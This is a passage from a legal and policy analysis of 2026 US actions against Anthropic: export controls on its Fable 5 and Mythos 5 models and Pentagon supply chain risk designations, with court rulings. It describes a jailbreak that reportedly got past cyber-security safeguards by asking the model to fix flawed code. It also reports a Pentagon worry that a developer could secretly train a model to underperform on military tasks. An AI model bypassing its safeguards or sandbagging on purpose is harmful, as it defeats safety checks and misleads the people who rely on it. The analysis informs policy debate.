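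Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on interim controls for emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* adds that Anthropic faced criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply.

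The regulation fits the letter badly because it concerns particular countries and users, while the letter applied equally to a hospital in Britain and an intelligence service in Russia. The section on emerging technology also poses a problem, because it applies to technologies that the government has identified through a process with public notice and comment. In a letter released by the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June whether his department had followed that process.

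It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. The clearest thing to control is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer sends a question, so a control on them would mainly affect the company's own foreign employees. The government could try to control the model's answers instead, since the regulations cover information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Working attack code might qualify, as might missile-guidance code, an example given by Just Security. However, Lutnick's letter named the two models and didn't specify any kind of answer.

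The remaining question is whether access to a model is itself an export. BIS told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export, and those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had the power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's likely answer, that a foreign laboratory can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the replies. Anthropic has complained about this practice, known as distillation. But export rules let companies release finished software to foreigners in the United States even though a determined engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it. The possibility of distillation should therefore not be enough to make every conversation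 with Fable an export.

Rozenshtein called the legal authority plausible, while the Harvard essay called it novel and uncertain. They differ partly because Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published the letter, and could not yet see how poorly its grounds matched its scope.

### Notice and court review

BIS did not have to notify Anthropic before the order took effect or get other departments to agree to it. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, including requests to resume exports that an order has stopped. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that "is informed" letters don't necessarily go through the same process, and that this one had not, according to S&P Global (2026).

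Courts can do little about export-control decisions, because section 4821 of title 50 of the US Code exempts them from the usual review for arbitrariness. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or goes beyond the statute. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington allowed Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile maker, to argue that officials had gone beyond the statute, but held that the argument would succeed only if they had made an obvious and extreme error. The company lost its request for a preliminary injunction.

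This standard matters for the lawsuit that Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, filed in Washington on 23 June. Legion had built its platform on Fable and has employees in Canada. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), it argued that Lutnick had exceeded his powers under the Act and that a model's output is protected informational material. BIS's old opinions on remote access help Legion, but a judge who found the question debatable would have to rule for the government, even if the judge thought Legion had the better argument. The department lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which removed most of what Legion wanted the court to undo.

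### The evidence, on and off the record

The letter cited a risk that foreign military intelligence would get the models, according to Freifeld of Reuters, who saw a copy. Outside the letter, the dispute was about a jailbreak, a way of making a model do what its safeguards should prevent. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no specific details and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the technique was essentially to ask Fable to read a body of code and fix its flaws. The company had watched a demonstration that found a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known. It maintained that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without a jailbreak.

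David Sacks gave the fullest public account of the government's side, though he had stepped down as the White House's AI czar in March. He wrote on X that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Sacks compared what the jailbreak made possible to a cyber weapon. He also denied any link to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

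In July Kessler told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation. Asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have run its test days before the order, while the partner reportedly warned the White House only one day before. If both dates are right, the test probably came too early to assess the jailbreak, and Kessler's answer doesn't establish who checked the jailbreak before Lutnick signed the order.

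Most of the other details come from unnamed sources, who identify the partner as Amazon. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, called senior officials on Thursday 11 June, according to *A warning from Amazon* (Nolan, 2026). Amazon would not discuss this, and Kessler would neither confirm nor deny it. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and rents it computing power, so it stood to lose money from the order, but it also develops its own models. Politico's source said the government had asked Amazon for its opinion, which would make the warning look less like an attempt to hurt a competitor.

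Two other important claims are unconfirmed. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable before release and approved it. If so, the order reversed the government's own decision. Semafor's sources said officials suspected that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, which, if true, would make the government's haste much easier to defend. Semafor could not establish what evidence supported the suspicion, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had never raised the matter with the company.

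The sources also disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. Someone familiar with the company told Nolan it had 90 minutes to withdraw its model, while a senior White House official told Politico that officials had begged it for hours to cooperate. Both could be true if the 90 minutes followed hours of calls. Amodei apparently argued on those calls that the bypass was narrow. Neither side has published a record of what the officials asked him to fix or what he offered.

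Lutnick signed the letter, but Politico, as cited by Transformer, reported that the discussions also involved Kessler, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, and White House aides Will Scharf, Richard Walters and Walker Barrett. Bessent reportedly told Amodei on one call that he was making a bad decision. The chief of staff, Susie Wiles, joined his later push to reopen access.

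### What the order did to employees and customers

Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to models they had helped to build. The letter counted people on temporary work visas as foreign, but not permanent residents. Rozenshtein warned that the restriction could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw. On 26 June, two weeks into the order, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5.

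Customers had to find out quickly which of their systems depended on the two models. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, advised companies to look for software that automatically switched to Anthropic's newest model and to identify which of their employees were foreign nationals. After access returned under a licence, a company that overlooked a foreign national among its programmers could have broken export law by letting that person use an ordinary coding tool.

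Al Carns, a member of the British parliament, said British hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable. Allied governments had relied on Mythos to find flaws in critical systems, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. On 14 June more than 80 cyber-security executives and experts told the US government in an open letter that it had "taken the best models away from defenders", Cybersecurity Dive reported. Some of them presumably used or sold products built on these models, but their objection is serious because attackers could still use other models to look for the same flaws.

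### OpenAI's limited launch

On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly relaxed the order on Anthropic, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 in three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna. At the government's request, OpenAI first released them only to a small group of partners, and it told the government who was taking part. OpenAI called the restriction a short-term step and objected to making it the default, saying it kept the best tools from users and defenders. The administration later approved a wider release.

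| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Above every other model on sale, according to an unnamed official | Advanced, but no published comparison with Fable |
| Timing | Three days after launch | Before general release |
| Instrument | Binding licence requirement, with penalties | White House request |
| Reason | Risk of use by foreign military intelligence, and a jailbreak | Advanced capabilities |
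| Access in the meantime | None for two weeks, then about 100 organisations for Mythos 5 | A small group of partners |
| Length | 18 days | "Coming weeks", by OpenAI's forecast at launch |

The government treated the two companies differently. OpenAI could plan its launch around a request, while Anthropic, under threat of prosecution, had to withdraw a product that customers were already using. Timing explains some of the difference. A company can't delay a model that is already on the market, and a flaw in a public model is more urgent than one in an unreleased model. By 26 June the results had become more similar, since selected partners could use Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 and the general public could use neither.

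Cooperation may explain more of the difference. If Sacks's account is correct, officials asked both companies for something and compelled only the one that refused. But OpenAI received its request after the government had issued its order on Anthropic, and Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process. OpenAI's agreement is therefore weak evidence that it thought the request reasonable.

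GPT-5.5 is the better comparison for the order itself, because it was already on sale on 12 June and Anthropic said it could find the same flaws. An administration official told Axios that other models on the market did not exceed the level Mythos had reached, so they posed a different risk. UK AISI's tests of an earlier Mythos checkpoint and GPT-5.5 involved too few runs to settle this. The House members asked Lutnick whether his department had evaluated all models against the same standard, and requested the results. No such results are public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the department restricted the more dangerous model or only the one it had been warned about.

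### The government's case and its critics

The strongest evidence for the government is Anthropic's decision to hold back the first Mythos model. Fable gave the public the same class of model, with safeguards as the main protection. If Amazon's researchers could get past those safeguards after two days, foreign intelligence services might too. Lutnick therefore had reason to act quickly, and a public notice describing the jailbreak would have helped attackers copy it. Two days before the letter arrived, Amodei had published an essay arguing that the government should be able to block models with unacceptable risks.

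The government can also argue that the order led to a fix. Anthropic built a filter that it did not have on 12 June, and government testers confirmed that it worked against the technique. This shows that there was a weakness to fix, but not how dangerous it was. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed no capability unique to its models. It also warned that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases, since none can yet prevent every jailbreak.

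Lutnick's decision to include Mythos 5 is harder to explain. Its approved users already had the cyber capabilities that Fable's safeguards were supposed to block, so a jailbreak of Fable gave them nothing new. The government may have worried about foreign organisations among those users, but it could have dealt with them separately. The letter also focused on nationality, so an American criminal could legally have kept using the jailbreak if Anthropic had been able to keep Fable running for citizens.

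The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) objected mainly to how the administration made its decision. The Commerce Department, which had only a consultative role in designing the classified tests, acted on a tip from another company before those tests could exist. The center inferred that officials might cut future reviews short, which would give developers little reason to submit their models. It also thought Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon might have influenced the decision, though allies of the administration denied this. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth weakened that denial by celebrating the order as proof that his department had been right to throw Anthropic out.

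EFF considers export controls "uniquely susceptible to abuse", especially when officials impose them without clear standards. It also objects on free speech grounds. Its challenge to encryption controls in the 1990s helped establish that the First Amendment protects software code. That precedent helps Anthropic less than EFF suggests, because the programmers in those cases wanted to publish their code, while Anthropic keeps its own secret. The precedent may protect people who use Fable to write or learn, but courts have not decided whether it does.

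The five senators who warned in August that customers might turn to Chinese models accepted that the security concerns might be real. But they noted in their letter that one Chinese laboratory's share price had roughly doubled after the order (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). That rise reflects investors' expectations and doesn't measure how many customers left. Still, a government that restricts a model to protect the country has to consider how many customers might switch to Chinese models, and the department has published no estimate of this.

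### What a sound restriction order contains

A restriction order should begin with written findings that name the model version, describe the dangerous capability, explain who tested it and how, and compare the model with rivals already on sale. The jailbreak itself can go in a classified annex. Lutnick's letter gave a legal ground and a general risk but no technical findings, so Anthropic had to guess which report the government was relying on. The Atlantic Council would require a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm", sent to congressional committees within 48 hours. The deadline is sensible, but the standard is too strict, because the government would have to wait until somebody had done damage. A demonstrated capability and a realistic way to misuse it should be enough.

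An order should restrict no more than the risk requires. Lutnick's order covered every use of two models by nearly everyone who was not American. He could have left Mythos 5 out of the order, exempted the employees working on a fix, or given Anthropic a few days to block the jailbreak technique. Restricting only Fable's answers about cyber-security might not have worked, since the jailbreak apparently looked like a request to fix ordinary code. In that case, he could have suspended Fable's programming functions and allowed other uses, such as a teacher in Canada planning lessons.

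An emergency order also needs an end date. The June order was to remain in force until BIS sent another letter. The Atlantic Council proposes that such orders expire after 30 days unless the government renews them with new evidence, but the June order lasted only 18 days, so that limit would not have ended it. A better model is the temporary restraining order that a federal judge can issue without hearing the other side. It lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for good reason. Under that limit, the June order would have expired on 26 June, and Lutnick would have had to justify keeping Fable off the market for the last four days.

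Anthropic had many meetings with officials but no hearing. It argued its case in private with the department that had issued the order, and nobody outside could later check what either side had said. A company should be able to present its evidence within about a week to someone who took no part in the decision. If the evidence is secret, that person can be a judge or a security-cleared official from another department. War on the Rocks would place the burden of proof on the government throughout, which makes sense because the government chose to act first and can repeat the test that alarmed it.

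Finally, the order should state what the company has to do to get it lifted. Six days after the letter, the House members were still asking Lutnick what criteria he would use and who would decide. The conditions should cover only the danger described in the findings. The new classifier would have been a good condition from the start, since Anthropic could build it and CAISI could check whether it worked. Anthropic's promise to coordinate with the government on future models would not have been a suitable condition, because it did nothing to repair Fable.

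## Excluding a company from government contracts: Anthropic and the Pentagon

The export controls on Anthropic's models ended after 18 days, but the Pentagon has been trying to exclude the company from its contracts since March 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk twice on the same day, under two statutes. Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco struck down one designation in August, and the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other in September. Because the facts were nearly the same in both cases, comparing them helps show which parts of a law protect a supplier that has angered the government.

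### The contract dispute

According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. Its terms let these customers analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. With those two limits in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after an 18-month review. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

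That autumn the two sides began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put the "any lawful use" clause he wanted from Anthropic into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Other developers agreed to that standard, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The demand therefore applied to all AI contractors, and the complaint of selective use concerns what the government did after Anthropic refused.

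Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, exchanged emails and draft clauses from 4 December to 4 March. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address, so a promise to stay within the law did not satisfy him. A use can be lawful only because Congress has not considered it yet.

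At the 24 February meeting, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. But he threatened the company with either a supply chain risk designation or an order under the Defense Production Act if it did not meet his demands by 5 p.m. on 27 February.

### Four actions in five days

President Trump posted an order at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at once, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. The deadline had not yet passed, but Amodei had publicly refused the day before. Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate the company a supply chain risk, and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with it. Lawyers call this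 kind of ban a secondary boycott, because it puts pressure on the target through third parties. Read literally, the ban would have stopped an airline that carries soldiers from using Claude to answer passengers' emails.

On 3 March Hegseth signed the formal designations, one under section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, which covers the armed forces, and the other under section 4713 of title 41, which covers public contracts. Anthropic sued on 9 March, challenging the two posts and the section 3252 designation in San Francisco and the section 4713 designation in Washington. Anthropic (2026) stated in its appeal brief that it did not receive the written section 4713 determination until 19 March, so it had to sue before seeing it.

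Michael wrote the four pages of reasons for the section 3252 designation on 2 March, the first working day after Hegseth had announced it, according to Lin's judgment. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be relying on a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He also said that a difficult negotiation had become a security threat. In his account, Anthropic had insisted on restrictive terms and a role in approving operations, then used the talks for publicity, become "increasingly hostile" in the press, and questioned how the military was using its technology.

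### What each side could fairly argue

The Pentagon first argues that an elected president should decide how the military fights, not the head of a software company. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him on 4 December that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. That would be a poor arrangement during a missile attack, even if the company always agreed.

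The department also has a technical argument. In July, Justice Department lawyers described AI models as "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them like hardware, Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge*. Developers train their models to refuse some requests, and Anthropic strongly opposes two military uses. It could train a future version of Claude to do those tasks badly, and testers might not notice. Ending Anthropic's contract would not remove this danger, because other contractors build Claude into products they sell to the military. The department can worry about this without being certain it will happen, and misjudging the risk could get soldiers killed.

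However, there is little evidence that Anthropic would do any of this. Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive talking to another supplier questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The government did not identify anything the company had done to stop that use, and Amodei told the Pentagon he had no objection to it.

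Anthropic answered that a supplier may decline to sell its product for uses it considers unsafe, and that the customer can then buy from someone else. It also said it could not do what Michael feared, because once the Pentagon has installed a Claude model, Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts, change the model or shut it off. A new version goes into use only after the department and its cloud providers have tested it. The government offered no evidence against this account. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation, but in a second declaration a week later he discussed only the risk from updates.

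The remaining danger, a secretly altered update, is real but applies to every developer. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque model. The Pentagon distrusted Anthropic in particular, so the dispute depended on the reasons for that distrust.

### The retaliation test

A company that claims retaliation under the First Amendment has to show three things:

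1. It engaged in protected speech.
2. The government's action would discourage an ordinary person from continuing to speak.
3. The speech was a substantial motive for the action.

If the company succeeds, the government can still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech, not merely that it could have.

Lin found that Anthropic had shown all three. Amodei had published an essay in January about the dangers of AI in surveillance and autonomous weapons, discussed them with the *New York Times* on 12 February, and announced his refusal on 26 February. The government replied that contract talks are not speech. Lin disagreed, partly because of the Supreme Court's ruling for the National Rifle Association in *Vullo*, and partly because Amodei was arguing about the proper limits of military AI as well as about one contract. The government did not dispute that its actions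 would discourage others from speaking. Lin relied largely on officials' statements to establish the motive. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal", and Michael had listed its conduct in the press as one reason its risk level had gone up.

It was harder to establish whether the Pentagon would have treated a company the same way if the company had refused its terms without speaking publicly. The government said it would have. Lin answered that the Pentagon had praised Anthropic and given it security clearances during the two years its limits had been in place, and that nobody there had recorded a supply chain concern before the dispute became public. The government's lawyers also said Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract allowed. Lin reasoned that accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have removed that fear, so the refusal could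 not have been the whole reason for the Pentagon's treatment of the company.

Her conclusion is very persuasive for the secondary boycott, because Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms explains why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, but not why it would forbid a contractor to use Claude for civilian work. Her conclusion is somewhat less persuasive for the designation. Hegseth had threatened the designation on 24 February and made clear that Anthropic could avoid it by accepting his terms, which suggests that the refusal was the cause. But Amodei had already published his essay and given his interview by then, so the order of events does not settle the matter.

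Two later events also count against the government. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designations, Michael sent Amodei a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". A department would be unlikely to hurry to sign with a supplier that it expected to sabotage its software, though it might forgive one that changed its terms. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using the model. This is weaker evidence, because Lin had already suspended the bans, and a government can use a model to look for software flaws without trusting it in combat.

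The government also asked for the more lenient test that courts apply when it acts as an employer or a customer. Under this test, from a line of cases that began with *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), courts weigh the speaker's interest against the government's need to get its work done. Lin refused to apply it because a customer does not normally tell other companies whom they may do business with. She added that the government would have lost under it anyway, since its bans went far beyond any risk it had identified.

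### Judge Lin's two rulings

Lin's first ruling, on 26 March, was a preliminary injunction, which suspends an action while a lawsuit continues. It covered Trump's directive, Hegseth's boycott and the section 3252 designation, but left the Pentagon free to replace Claude by ordinary means. The government appealed without asking for an emergency stay, and both sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. This weakened the government's claim of urgency. By August, the government had complied with the injunction for five months without showing any harm to national security.

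On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims without a trial, because the important facts were not in dispute. She found that the government had retaliated against the company and denied it due process. Companies have no right to a federal contract, but they do have a right to be considered for one on the same terms as everyone else. Before the government takes away that right and damages a company's reputation, it must normally warn the company, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply. The government can act first in an emergency, for instance if a suspected terrorist group is about to move its money.

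Lin saw no emergency. Secrecy was no reason to deny Anthropic a chance to reply either, since the government later filed its whole record on the court's public docket. A reply could have made a difference, because Michael's main technical claim was wrong and Anthropic could have corrected it in a letter.

Lin found more grounds in Section 3252, which Congress passed in 2010 out of concern that a global supply chain would let attackers plant malicious code or counterfeit parts in military systems. She read it as a law about hidden attacks and could not see how it applied to a supplier that states its terms openly. In her view, a company does not become an adversary of the United States by being stubborn in a negotiation.

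She also found that Hegseth had not followed the required procedure. He can exclude a supplier only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and he must tell Congress which ones he considered. In identical letters to six congressional committees, he ruled out such measures without discussing any. The obvious one was to stop buying Claude. The government argued that this would not address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor, but Michael had not mentioned that problem in his memo, and ordinary rules on barred companies already restrict many subcontracts.

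The Pentagon's regulations require a risk assessment from its Under Secretary for Intelligence. Michael wrote the assessment instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic. He explained that his office had taken over this work for AI after a reorganisation, but he did not claim that the department had changed the rule. This was probably the most damaging of the errors, because the official who judged whether the company was hostile had been arguing with it for three months.

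Lin concluded that the stated reasons appeared to be a pretext. Hegseth had announced the outcome before anyone wrote the analysis, and the government changed its main justification during the lawsuit. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because the company had not supported it well enough. She also ruled for some agencies that had done nothing against Anthropic or had taken only interim steps.

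Lin set aside Hegseth's directive and the section 3252 designation. She also granted a permanent injunction, because setting those aside would not have stopped agencies from carrying out Trump's order again. She denied the government's request to delay the injunction for seven days. MeriTalk noted that the Pentagon can still lawfully choose a different AI supplier.

### Two definitions of a supply chain risk

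The D.C. Circuit had to apply a different law, section 4713, which Congress passed in 2018 as part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Agencies have rarely used it, according to Notice & Comment. Section 4713 resembles section 3252 but differs in some important words.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might create the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
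| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Who can use the power | The Pentagon and the military departments | The head of any executive agency |
| What it covers | National security systems | Information technology more broadly |
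| Notice to the company | None required in advance | Notice and 30 days to reply, which an agency can postpone in urgent cases |
| Less intrusive measures | Must not be reasonably available | Must not be reasonably available |
| Where to sue | A district court | The D.C. Circuit |

The word "adversary" suggests someone who wants to harm the United States, while "any person" includes a friendly supplier. "Subvert" also sounds more hostile than "manipulate", although both words follow "sabotage" in a list. An official who wants to exclude an American company over a disagreement will therefore find section 4713 easier to use, unless courts require the notice.

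### The D.C. Circuit's decision

On 8 April Judges Karen Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while they heard the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the panel as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's AI supply during a conflict. This comparison favoured the government partly because it left out harm to anyone but Anthropic. Contractors had to find and remove Claude, and other suppliers had reason to keep quiet. Employees of OpenAI and Google, which compete with Anthropic, filed a brief supporting it in their personal capacities.

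At the hearing on 19 May, Katsas and Rao focused on how unpredictable AI models are. Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The two judges also suggested that the government's lack of trust in a supplier could be reason enough to treat its model as a risk.

The court ruled for the government on 25 September by two votes to one. Katsas wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the statute or the Constitution, and that balancing the risks of new technology was part of his job. According to National Law Review, the majority held that a company can pose a supply chain risk without hostile or malicious intent if its actions could deny, disrupt or limit something the government considers necessary for its operations. Anthropic's attempt to restrict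 how the Pentagon used Claude could meet that test.

The retaliation claim failed because the majority did not accept that Anthropic's speech had caused the designation. The panel had taken a similar view in April, describing the company's refusal as the impetus for Hegseth's decision, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The Pentagon had also missed steps that section 4713 requires in advance, but the majority held that the errors were harmless.

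The majority's reading of the statute is reasonable. "Maliciously" applies to introducing an unwanted function, and the text does not clearly extend it to extracting data or manipulating a product. Congress also chose "any person" over "adversary," a word used in the earlier law.

But the majority's reading is awkward because most software licences restrict what a customer may do, so almost any supplier could count as a risk. A company would then have to rely on the requirement that exclusion be necessary. Courts could avoid this by distinguishing limits in a contract from limits in the product. A model can still carry out surveillance when a contract forbids it, but training could remove that ability. Anthropic's two limits were only in the contract, and Lin found that the company had no technical means of enforcing them on Pentagon systems.

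Henderson dissented because she did not think Anthropic met the definition of a supply chain risk. The Clearinghouse's summary attributes the opposite view to her, but that must be a mistake, because it was the majority's position. At the May hearing she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach". She had also said she did "not see any evidence of maliciousness", Axios reported. Her side is helped by a common rule for reading statutes, under which judges often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific words before it. Read that way, "otherwise manipulate", which follows "sabotage", could mean secret tampering and exclude open bargaining.

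### Why the courts disagreed

The definitions explain much of the difference, but Anthropic also raised constitutional claims in both courts, and for those it mattered which actions the judges were reviewing. Lin had to rule on Trump's and Hegseth's posts, which both announced the punishment and insulted the company. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing a formal designation that excluded Anthropic from certain Pentagon purchases. A refusal to accept contract terms is a believable reason for that narrower step, but not for the boycott, which the government admitted had no basis in any statute.

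The judges also disagreed about what had caused the designation. Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms and explained his refusal in public, and the First Amendment clearly protects the explanation. Lin treated the publicity as the reason for the punishment, while the D.C. Circuit's majority attributed the designation to the refusal. The record contains evidence for both. Lin's account fits Michael's memo better, because Michael wrote about the press when he could have relied on the contract terms alone.

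The definition probably affected the ruling on missed procedures too. Lin thought that Hegseth might have changed his mind if Anthropic had explained how its technology worked. Under the appeals court's reading, the company's limits on use could themselves be a risk, and nobody disputed that it had set them, so a letter about technical access would have made less difference. Even so, an agency that hears from a company first might choose a milder measure, so it is hard to be confident that the missing notice changed nothing. In August the D.C. Circuit had refused to assume that missing notice made no difference for Hesai, a Chinese company that the Pentagon had put on a list.

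The judges' politics may have played a part but do not explain everything. President Biden appointed Lin, and Trump appointed Katsas and Rao. But President George H. W. Bush, a Republican, appointed Henderson to the court, and she sided with Anthropic.

### What remains in force

| Government action | Effect | Court ruling | Still in force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's directive, 27 February | Agencies stop using Anthropic's technology | Unlawful (Lin) | No |
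| Hegseth's boycott, 27 February | Military contractors stop all business with Anthropic | Unlawful (Lin) | No |
| Section 3252 designation, 3 March | Excludes Anthropic from work on national security systems | Unlawful (Lin) | No |
| Section 4713 designation, 3 March | Excludes Anthropic from covered Pentagon purchases | Lawful (D.C. Circuit) | Yes |

The exclusion therefore still affects military contractors. National Law Review advises them to treat the section 4713 order as binding, look for direct and indirect uses of Claude in their work, and check the scope of any certificate before signing it. A contractor may have to certify that it does not use Claude on a Pentagon project, but it can use Claude for unrelated customers now that Hegseth's boycott is gone. The difficult cases are those that mix the two, such as a programming team that uses the same tools for military and civilian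 products.

The effects began well before any court ruled. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and to add the restriction to current and future contracts. Trade associations told Lin that their members had lost contracts and were having to rebuild products. One company that had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is not part of the military. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns.

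Anthropic estimated that the full set of bans would cost it several billion dollars in 2026, and it expected to lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients. The estimate covers the boycott as well as the designations, so the section 4713 order alone should cost it less. The government replied that Anthropic's revenue was growing, but it relied on reports from April and June, when Lin's injunction was already protecting the company. It is unclear how much business Anthropic still has with the Pentagon. The Clearinghouse says the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic after the designation, while the government told Lin that the company's federal contracts had not yet ended.

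On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, and no ruling has been publicly reported yet. Such rehearings are uncommon and require a majority of the court's active judges to agree. If the court refuses, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

The California judgment may also be appealed. National Law Review, writing after the D.C. Circuit's decision, reported no further action in the California case since the permanent injunction. The government normally has 60 days to appeal such a judgment, which would have given it until about the end of October. Its earlier appeal to the Ninth Circuit concerned the preliminary injunction, which matters little now that Lin has issued a final judgment.

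### The words and steps that decided the outcome

Drafters of an exclusion law should first decide whether it is for enemies or for unsuitable suppliers. The Pentagon may have good reason to stop using a model whose developer disagrees with its missions, but it can do that without calling the developer a threat to national security. The word "adversary" limited section 3252 to something like sabotage. Section 4713 instead says "any person", which can be sensible because an American employee can sabotage a system too. But a law with that wording should state whether the person has to intend harm and whether an openly negotiated limit on use can count as manipulation. Section 4713 stated neither, and the two sides spent six months arguing about it.

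The law should protect a company's lawful refusal of the government's terms as well as its speech. The First Amendment did not help Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit once the majority had decided that the company's refusal caused its exclusion. A company that refused without commenting publicly would have an even weaker case. A statute could let an agency stop buying from a company that refuses its terms but forbid the agency to use the refusal alone as evidence of a security risk.

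Anthropic won under section 3252 but lost under section 4713, even though section 4713 gives companies more procedural rights. The requirement of advance notice gave little protection because the Pentagon could skip the notice and still keep the designation in place. A law could make an exclusion lapse unless the agency gives notice and hears the company's reply within a fixed time, even when the agency had good reason to act first. A court would then not have to guess whether the reply would have changed the official's mind.

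The overlap between the statutes also favoured the government. Hegseth used both on the same day, on nearly the same facts, so Anthropic had to win in two courts to do business freely with the Pentagon again, and a loss in either would keep it out of many purchases. Congress could require an agency to choose one exclusion power for each set of facts, and could assign review of the decision to a single court.

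## Telling selective use from an ordinary security decision

Judge Lin and the D.C. Circuit's majority read much the same record and disagreed about why the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic. People outside the government usually have less to go on, perhaps a short order, a few posts and reports from unnamed officials. They can still check six things: how officials treated similar companies, when they acted, what they said, whether the measure fits the risk they named, whether they skipped their usual steps, and whether they passed over a milder option. Any of these checks can make selective use seem more or less likely than it is.

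### Comparing the company with its rivals

A comparator is a company in the same relevant position as the target. The reason officials gave should determine which features are relevant, and it is best to list those features before checking which companies share them. If officials say that foreign spies could use a model to break into networks, the relevant features are how well the model can carry out such attacks, who can use it, how well its safeguards hold and whether the developer has fixed known faults. The developer's politics are not relevant. If a rival matches the target on every feature and officials left it alone, they should explain why they treated the two companies differently.

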